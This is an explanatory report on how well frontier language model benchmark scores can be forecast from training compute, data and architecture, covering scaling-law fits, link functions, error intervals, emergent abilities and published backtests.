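# How predictable frontier AI benchmark scores are from compute, data and architecture, and what limits the forecast

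## What is predicted, from what, and how the error is counted

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An AI model's benchmark score is the share it gets right, usually given as a percentage. Training a large language model (a system that learns to continue text and can then answer questions) costs so much that developers can typically do it only once at full size, so they try to predict the score beforehand. Forecasters and governments also try to predict the scores of models that others will train. These predictions are usually based on the computation and data used in training and the model's architecture.

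### The score

A model can have different scores on the same benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a typical benchmark, is a multiple-choice test with up to ten answer options per question in subjects from mathematics to law. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, reports 56.2% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses leaderboard data in which the same model scores 52%, about four percentage points (pp) lower. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, models a score as an observation that depends on the model, the version of the test, the prompting, the computation allowed while answering and the judge that marks the answers, plus an error term. A forecast must specify all five conditions so that its accuracy can be checked.

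A forecast also has to specify which kind of accuracy it predicts. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST, as summarised by Executive Gov, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions.

### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The common estimate is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) it is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. For each token, the network uses about two operations per parameter to process the text, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four more.

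Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) = 5.88 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 6ND estimate of training compute is accurate enough for forecasting. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

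D measures only the amount of training data, not its composition. Chinchilla's training text was 45% from a broad web collection and 30% from books, with the rest from news, code and other sources. A developer could change that mix completely without changing C.

Architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how its parts connect. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape had little effect on loss when they held the parameter count, N, fixed. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. That result covers only loss and only variations on the transformer, so it doesn't justify ignoring architecture when comparing benchmark scores across developers.

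### Loss and the basic scaling law

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to the true next token, and lower is better. Loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that always assigned the true token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss or score to compute, parameters or data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and proposed the form on which most later work builds:

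L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The original constants turned out to be substantially wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published figure, refitted the law and got 2,085 for B instead of 411, and 0.366 for the data exponent b instead of 0.285. The difference matters in practice. The original constants imply that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, the new ones about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla actually had. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the trouble to rounded values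 and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. With their constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739 nats.

About 92% of that loss is E, which scaling cannot reduce. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes a hundred times the compute, would lower the loss only to about 1.886.

These constants are quoted much more precisely than they are known. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate. The early stopping also led to an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent relating model size to compute, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval so narrow would take some 600,000 training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) call this form of the law arguably still the most popular, and in *Ambiguous Fits* they show that a curve can fit the data well and still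 forecast poorly. On synthetic data, two curves with fitting losses within 1% of the best possible gave estimates that differed 74.6-fold for the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data.

Converting a predicted loss into a benchmark score requires a link function, usually S-shaped, which adds its own errors.

### Three forecasting tasks

People use "predicting benchmark scores" for three different jobs. What separates them is the information set, meaning everything the forecaster is allowed to know. (How far an information set can reduce uncertainty about the score, even in ideal hands, is its mutual information with the score.)

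A developer predicting its next model from its own smaller runs has the most information to work with, because it chooses the data and architecture and can hold them constant while size grows. But the small runs must be well tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law for loss to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. Trying only 4 or 16 settings of the hyperparameters (such as learning rate) at each size was not enough to estimate a law reliably, but with 256 settings the law was accurate.

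An outsider predicting a model's score from published inputs has to compare models whose developers used different data and methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) takes this approach, relating the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release period and developer. The inputs are often not public. In Costa's record of 62 selected systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones have no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026.

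A forecast of the best score at a future date applies to whichever model is best by then, so it has to account for how fast developers add compute and how fast their methods improve. Because the target is a maximum, one unusually good model can move it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed models and 38 benchmarks on one capability scale and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. They extended that trend three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028, using dates rather than compute figures.

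A low error rate on one of these forecasting tasks is weak evidence of a low error rate on the others. If a developer can predict its own next model's score to within a point, that doesn't show that an outsider could do the same, or that either could predict next year's highest score.

### Why scores need a different scale

The table lists ten open models, with parameters, tokens and scores from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The compute column is 6ND, or six times parameters times tokens. The last two columns come from a curve fitted to the first nine models. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest by compute, was held back as a test.

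| Model (chat version) | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | Curve | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 9bn | 8tn | 4.3 × 10²³ | 39% | 37.6% | +1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8bn | 15tn | 7.2 × 10²³ | 36% | 40.6% | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8bn | 15tn | 7.2 × 10²³ | 38% | 40.6% | −2.6 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 34bn | 3.6tn | 7.3 × 10²³ | 45% | 40.7% | +4.3 |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 110bn | 3tn | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 48% | 46.7% | +1.3 |
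| Gemma-2-27B | 27bn | 13tn | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 45% | 47.0% | −2.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 72bn | 7tn | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 54% | 49.2% | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70bn | 15tn | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 52% | 53.7% | −1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70bn | 15tn | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 53% | 53.7% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (held back) | 72bn | 18tn | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 56% | 55.0% | +1.0 |

Any sloping straight line that predicts score from the logarithm of compute eventually gives values below 0% or above 100%, because log compute has no bounds. The line fitted to the nine models rises 13.9 pp for every tenfold increase in compute. It looks fine within the range of the data, but it gives 112% at 10²⁹ FLOP and −13% at 10²⁰.

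The usual cure is the logit, the log-odds ln(p/(1−p)) of a score p between 0 and 1. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60, so the scale stretches without limit towards both ends. The curve in the table is a straight line on that scale:

ln(p/(1−p)) = 0.564 × log₁₀(C) − 13.839

A forecast made in logits always stays between 0 and 100% when converted back to per cent, and at 10²⁹ FLOP it gives about 93%. The same gain in logits adds a different number of percentage points depending on the starting score. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 logits on MMLU-Pro, which would lift a model from 30% to 49% but only from 85% to 93%.

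The logit fit still has problems near 0 and 100%. At 10²⁰ FLOP the fitted curve gives 7%, below the 10% expected from blind guessing on a test with ten options, so Mertens and colleagues correct the scores for guessing before they take logits. Ho and colleagues point out that faulty questions may keep even a perfect model below 100%. Scores of exactly 0 or 100% have infinite logits, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes the standard fix, which is to clip them slightly inwards first.

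### Four measures of error

A residual is the observed score minus the score on the fitted curve. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the residuals, ignoring their sign. For the nine fitted models, the MAE is 2.6 percentage points.

R² compares the curve's errors with those of a forecast that gives every model the average score. The squared deviations from the nine-model average of 45.6% add up to 366, and those from the curve add up to 80. R² is 1 − 80/366 = 0.78, so compute accounts for 78% of the variation in this small sample. R² depends heavily on how varied the sample is, so the same typical error of 2.6 pp would go with a much lower R² among models of similar size and a higher one across a wider range of sizes.

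Both measures look backwards. For the held-back Qwen2.5-72B the curve gives 55.0%, and a forecaster should attach a range to that. A confidence interval is a range for the curve itself, for the average score of models with this much compute. A prediction interval is a range for the one new model. With s for the spread of the residuals (0.139 logits), n for the number of models, x for log compute and x̄ for its average, the two standard errors are

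curve: s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 0.090 logits

new model: s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²) = 0.166 logits

With nine models, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way. After conversion to per cent, the confidence interval runs from 50% to 60% and the prediction interval from 45% to 64%. The extra 1 under the second root accounts for the new model's own scatter. More data would shrink the width of the confidence interval towards zero, but if the scatter stayed the same, the prediction interval would never get narrower than about 48% to 62%.

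The true score, 56%, falls inside both intervals. This is weak evidence for the method, because the held-back model used only 1.2 times the compute of the largest fitted model. The formulas also assume that residuals are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, but several of these models are closely related, so their residuals may not be independent. Prediction intervals tend to be too narrow in practice. freerangestats.info's *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which 95% prediction intervals contained the true value only 71% to 87% of the time.

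*Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast of the loss in Marin, a large public training run. The forecast was frozen in August 2026, when the run was less than 4% complete. Over the next 14 evaluations, its mean absolute error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law, and all 14 outcomes fell inside its 90% intervals. But the evaluations were successive readings from a single run, so they amount to far fewer than 14 independent tests, and the run crashed before it was 15% complete.

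### Where the error comes from

Four sources of error sit behind these numbers.

- Unexplained variation is the spread in true scores among models with the same known inputs, of the kind that may separate Llama-3-8B from Yi-1.5-34B, nine points apart on almost identical compute.
- Uncertainty in the fitted curve arises because the forecaster has only a limited sample of models, and may have chosen the wrong shape of curve for them.
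- Measurement error is the difference between the score somebody reports and the score the model would average over repeated tests under the stated conditions.
- Change in the relation happens when new training methods, new kinds of data or a revised test move the curve after the forecaster has fitted it.

The confidence interval in the example covers only the sampling part of the uncertainty in the curve. The prediction interval adds unexplained variation and measurement error together, because nine single scores are not enough to separate them. Neither interval allows for a change in the relation. Economists have long had a similar list of error sources. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports Michael Clements and David Hendry's finding that the most persistent errors in macroeconomic forecasts come from structural shifts and misspecified models, neither of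 which a standard interval covers.

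## How a smooth training loss becomes an uneven benchmark score

As developers add compute, a model's training loss usually falls smoothly, but its benchmark scores can stall, jump or drop. Much of the difference comes from the calculation that converts the model's probabilities into scores. This effect is easiest to see in multiple-choice tests, where the calculation has only a few steps.

### From log probability to right or wrong

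In many multiple-choice tests the model doesn't write an answer. The testing software reads off the probability that the model assigns to the text of each option, and the most probable option counts as the model's choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break this calculation into four steps:

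1. Take the log probability of the correct answer, ln p(correct). This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. It concerns a single question, whereas training loss is an average over a large body of text.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability, p(correct), which is the chance of that answer among everything the model could have written.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, p(correct) / Σ p(option), to get the correct answer's share among them.
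4. Give a mark of 1 if the correct answer has the largest share, and 0 if it doesn't.

The wrong options play no part until step 3. From then on, a model can get better at producing the correct answer and still lose the mark. Here is an invented question with four options, of which A is correct:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (correct) | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Probability of B | 0.010 | 0.050 |
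| Probability of C | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Probability of D | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Log probability of A | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| A's share among the four | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

The larger model is twice as likely to produce the correct answer, so its loss on that answer is lower by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the probability of B, a wrong answer, has risen fivefold, so the larger model gets the question wrong. This could happen if the question asked for the capital of Australia and the larger model had learned to reply with an Australian city, which would make both Canberra and Sydney more probable. If five questions out of 100 went from right to wrong in this way and only three went from wrong to right, the score would fall by two points, even if the correct answer had become more probable on all 100.

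Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much each step weakens the correlation with compute. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), with up to 13 billion parameters. Each family included models or saved checkpoints trained with different amounts of compute. For every question, they calculated the correlation between compute and the model's result at each step.

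On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Converting it to an ordinary probability did not change the rank correlations, because the models stayed in the same order. When they divided that probability by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The correlations followed the expected order, from highest for log probability to lowest for right-or-wrong marking, in at least 82% of combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, and in 90% on the most favourable of three correlation measures.

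Predictability falls sharply at step 3 because the probability of the correct answer is a poor guide to the probabilities of the wrong ones. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the mark when three wrong options share the other 0.6 equally, but not when one wrong option has all of it. In the data, the probability on wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude among cases with the same probability on the correct one.

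These correlations are for single questions and don't measure how many points a forecast for a whole benchmark would miss by. The study didn't include a backtest, in which researchers fit a method to smaller models and test its predictions on larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong answers don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift matters only when a wrong option is close to overtaking the correct one. Still, averaging does seem to help. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that the average error over a collection of tests falls along a smooth exponential curve as loss decreases.

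### Forecasting in two steps or one

Most forecasters don't model the wrong answers at all. They fit a curve from loss to score and assume that it will hold for larger models. A two-step forecast first predicts the loss from parameters and tokens, using a scaling law like the one for Chinchilla, and then converts the loss into a score. For the second step, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a logistic link function:

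score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the floor, roughly the score from guessing, and a is the distance from the floor to the ceiling. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. Because scores rise as loss falls, k is negative when a is positive.

Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used them to forecast the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. All the models had the same kind of architecture and the same mix of data. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models combined. The main forecasts used the loss on the text of each test's correct answers instead of general training loss.

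The average error across eight tests was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. The table shows the sources of the 7-billion model's errors, as percentages of the true value. The middle column gives the link function's error when its input is the model's true loss. Bhagia and colleagues left the last two tests out of their main results because the ladder models' results on them were noisy.

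| Test | Step 1: predicted loss | Step 2: score from true loss | Both steps: score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| BoolQ | 11.4% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
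| WinoGrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On ARC-Challenge, the first step predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low a score for any given loss, so the final forecast was worse than either step alone. On Social IQa, the errors partly cancelled, so the small final error was due in part to luck.

The effect of an error in the predicted loss depends on where the model sits on the logistic curve. To a first approximation,

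error in score ≈ slope of the curve × error in loss + error of the curve itself

An error in the loss changes the forecast most near the midpoint of the curve, where scores rise fastest. The slope at the midpoint has size a|k|/4. Suppose a test has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and k is −10. At the midpoint, a score of 62.5%, an error of 0.02 in the loss moves the forecast by about 3.8 points. Near the floor, at a score of about 29%, the same error moves it by 0.7 points.

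Bhagia and colleagues checked whether fluctuations in the loss over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model could predict which forecasts would be bad. Across the ten tests, the size of these fluctuations had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. But most of that comes from WinoGrande, and the correlation among the other nine tests is only about 0.33.

A direct forecast skips the loss and fits a curve from compute, or from parameters and tokens, straight to the score. The evidence is mixed on whether this works better than a two-step forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues tried a single-step version, its average error was over 30 points for both large models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that direct forecasts were consistently more accurate when both kinds were fitted to models trained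 with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested on larger ones. This was true even though the two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better. The paper attributes the two-step forecasts' larger errors to mistakes compounding across the steps.

The two studies used different curves and different models, so neither is conclusive. The size of the extrapolation may also have mattered. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the two target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much.

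A direct forecast also needs small models that score clearly above the floor. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. When the small models all score near zero, curves that predict very different scores for larger models fit them equally well. The two-step method is attractive mainly because loss still differs between such small models.

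### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some abilities are missing in small models and appear abruptly once size or compute passes a certain level. Researchers call these abilities emergent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this usage to a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. If abilities really did arrive this way, no curve fitted to smaller models could predict them.

A coarse metric can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which a model's underlying score rises smoothly but the test reports only whether that score is above a threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold.

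Tests that demand an exact answer have a similar effect. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, every token must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is q¹⁰:

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first improvement in per-token accuracy, from 50% to 70%, would barely show on a test of 100 questions. The later, smaller improvement from 90% to 95% would add 25 points.

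The format of the question also affects when progress appears in the score. Bhagia and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by the probability of each answer's text, because this method shows progress in models of all sizes. When the test lists the options and asks for a letter instead, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many reported emergent abilities were artefacts of this kind. That explains some cases but not all. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), concluded that some abilities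 appear only once training loss falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains when continuous metrics are used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

That last result comes from small models, and much of the other evidence concerns changes during a single training run. An abrupt change during one run undermines the claim that every apparent jump is an artefact of the metric, but it doesn't show that scores will jump from one generation of frontier models to the next.

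The artefact explanation helps a forecaster only if somebody can measure the smooth quantity behind the score in small models and knows how it maps to the score. Switching to a continuous metric doesn't guarantee either. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer. It varies continuously, but it depends on the wrong options just as accuracy does, and it didn't recover the correlation with compute lost at step 3.

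### Predicting from more than the average loss

Two models can have the same average loss but do well on different tokens. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to use these differences by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the rest of a training run from its beginning. NeuNeu's inputs are the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of ordinary text, and that model's benchmark scores so far. They trained NeuNeu on data from 144 runs of open models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

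On 66 tests, the forecasting method NeuNeu had a mean absolute error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve that predicts scores from average loss. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve the model's true future loss, so its error came entirely from converting loss into a score. They also tested both methods on models unlike those in the training data, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that is not a pure transformer. The logistic curve's error was about four times as high on these models as on new runs of the kinds of model in the training data.

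Token-level losses supplied only about 10% of the improvement, or less than 0.2 points, which is less than the headline suggests. The rest came from replacing the logistic curve with a flexible network that used the run's earlier scores. The two methods also had different inputs, neither of which is available before training starts. The logistic curve used the future loss, whereas NeuNeu used the scores from the first 20% of the run.

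The size of the gain varied by test:

| Test | Always predicting the average | Logistic link | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

These are mean absolute errors in percentage points. On MMLU, the logistic curve barely beat a forecast that gave every model the average score from the training data, even when the curve was given the exact loss.

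*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces general text with worked solutions, which are closer to the test. An expert or a stronger model writes each solution, and the model under study is run on it token by token. The measures include how often the solution's next token is among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model is. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow the solution, so these proxy metrics can show progress while the benchmark score isn't improving. Combining ten basic measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 candidates, and a selection procedure picks one using only early checkpoints.

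Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and forecast its scores on ten tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points using proxy metrics, 5.9 using an exponential curve based on general loss, and 5.5 using a logistic curve based on training compute. The proxy forecasts were the most accurate on five of the ten tests. On HellaSwag they were off by 0.3 points, compared with 10.5 for the logistic curve, but on OpenBookQA they were off by 6.9 and the logistic curve was almost exactly right.

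All ten errors come from one training run, so the averages could be quite different for another model. Patel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the proxies' regular behaviour during one run also holds from small models to large ones, which a developer planning a new model needs to know. Their baseline was loss on general web text. Task-specific loss, which Bhagia and colleagues recommend as the safer general choice, would have been a stronger baseline.

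### Free-answer and agentic tests

Schaeffer and colleagues' mechanism, the accuracy of Bhagia and colleagues' ladder and Patel and colleagues' 18-fold extrapolation all concern multiple-choice tests. Hu and colleagues likewise tested only classification tasks, where the model picks from a fixed set of answers. None of these error figures carries over to tests where the model writes its own answer, or to agentic tests, where it works through many steps using tools such as a code editor. Patel and colleagues did use proxies on six harder reasoning tests, including competition mathematics and programming, but they were ranking 18 models, which is easier than predicting scores. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on general loss.

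A free-answer test has no short list of wrong options, so the calculation from step 3 onwards does not apply. The score depends on what the model writes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out that it therefore also depends on how testers sample the answers, including the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the number of attempts. A common metric is pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. More attempts can therefore reveal progress when the success rate per attempt is near zero, but they use more compute.

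Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier, so even weak models score above zero. They give the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. They then fit one S-curve to all the results, in which the score depends on β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of compute or model size and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

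Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, this method predicted the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three free-answer tests, the method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. The gap would probably be smaller elsewhere, because Van Adrichem and colleagues chose cases in which some models scored zero and others didn't, which is where the standard method is weakest. The GSM8K forecasts relied on training several copies of most small models with different random seeds. With one copy at each level of compute, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

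Van Adrichem and colleagues tested hints only on questions that a model answers in a single turn. For agentic tests, they suggest starting a model partway through a successful attempt, and they cite 2026 work by Yu and colleagues that used this kind of hint to rank models scoring near zero. *PACE* (2026) proposes predicting agentic scores from cheaper tests that measure some of the same skills. SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, which takes planning, writing code and checking it. Using cheaper tests could save money on evaluation, but a developer still has to train the model before running them. To forecast an agentic score before training, the developer would have to predict the scores on the cheaper tests and then convert them, which adds another step where errors can compound.

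## How accurate compute-based forecasts have been

In the broadest backtests, compute-based forecasts were off by an average of about 2 to 6 percentage points, and by much more on some tasks. Critics have used similar data to argue that scores on most tasks don't follow a predictable trend. Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides were often trying to predict different things.

### A tenfold step across different architectures

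Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, backtested benchmark forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The backtest covers 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. The models span five orders of magnitude in compute and were not all trained the same way.

Epoch AI used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens. It then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of parameters and tokens. This makes models comparable even if their developers chose different balances. Epoch AI then fitted an S-curve from scaled compute to score, leaving out the models at the top end, and compared the curve's predictions for those models with their actual scores.

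When extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, these forecasts had an average error of 6 points on aggregate scores, such as the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. The nine open models in the earlier MMLU-Pro example gained 13.9 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 6-point error is equivalent to misjudging a model's compute by a factor of 2.7.

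The error grew gradually as forecasts extended further beyond the fitted data. As with other direct fits, the method worked poorly when all the fitted models had low scores. Epoch AI extended its curve to forecast that BIG-Bench scores could pass the human level of 80% at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with roughly a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶. The 90% point was therefore about eight times the central estimate, even for an aggregate score.

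Single tasks were harder to predict. Epoch AI's forecasts had less than 10% error on more than half of the tasks but much larger errors on some, particularly multiple-choice tasks, where wrong answers can affect the score. The single-task forecasts were still more accurate than chance and a simple baseline that used each task's average.

### Why an average is easier to predict

When a forecaster predicts many tasks at once, some predictions are too high and others too low, so averaging cancels part of the error. Suppose the error on each task has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The error in the average of n tasks then has a standard deviation of

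σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here is what that gives, in percentage points, if σ is 15:

| Number of tasks | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| 25 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| No limit | 0 | 4.7 | 8.2 |

Averaging 25 tasks reduces the error from 15 points to 3 if the tasks' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between them, the error is 5.5 points, and adding more tasks can't bring it below 4.7.

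Forecast errors on different tasks are likely to be somewhat correlated because the same model is tested on all of them. If its developer used unusually good data, the model will probably score above the forecast on most tasks. Shared errors probably explain much of Epoch AI's 6-point error. If errors were independent, the typical error on each task would have to be about 30 points to produce a 6-point error in an average of 25 tasks, yet more than half of the BIG-Bench tasks had errors below 10%.

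An accurate forecast of a benchmark's overall score may also be of little use for predicting scores on its parts. Researchers at Apple, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, measured how closely the score on each MMLU subject tracked the overall MMLU score. R² was 0.99 for sociology but only 0.40 for college chemistry and 0.24 for "global facts". Noise in short tests may explain some of the low figures.

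### One developer, one recipe

In their main experiment, the Apple researchers kept nearly everything the same except scale. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, using the same type of architecture and 20 tokens per parameter. For each of twelve benchmarks, they fitted a curve to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The curve goes directly from compute to score:

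−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the score as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same factor. If that factor were 0.7, a model starting at 5% would reach 12%, 23%, 36%, 49%, 60% and 70% after six successive tenfold increases. The gains are largest in the middle, so the formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants.

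The researchers compared this power law with a "broken" power law, which has six constants and smoothly joins two different rates of progress. The table shows each law's mean absolute error on the larger runs, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Kind of test | Power law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Multiple choice | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 0.7 | 1.6 |
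| SciQ | Multiple choice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | Multiple choice | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| WinoGrande | Multiple choice | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | Short answer | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | Short answer | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | Missing last word | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | Programming | 1.5 | 0.7 |
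| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Before rounding, the power law and the broken power law were each more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. Their median errors were almost identical, at 1.7 points for the power law and 1.6 for the broken power law. The power law had a lower average error because the largest errors came from the broken power law.

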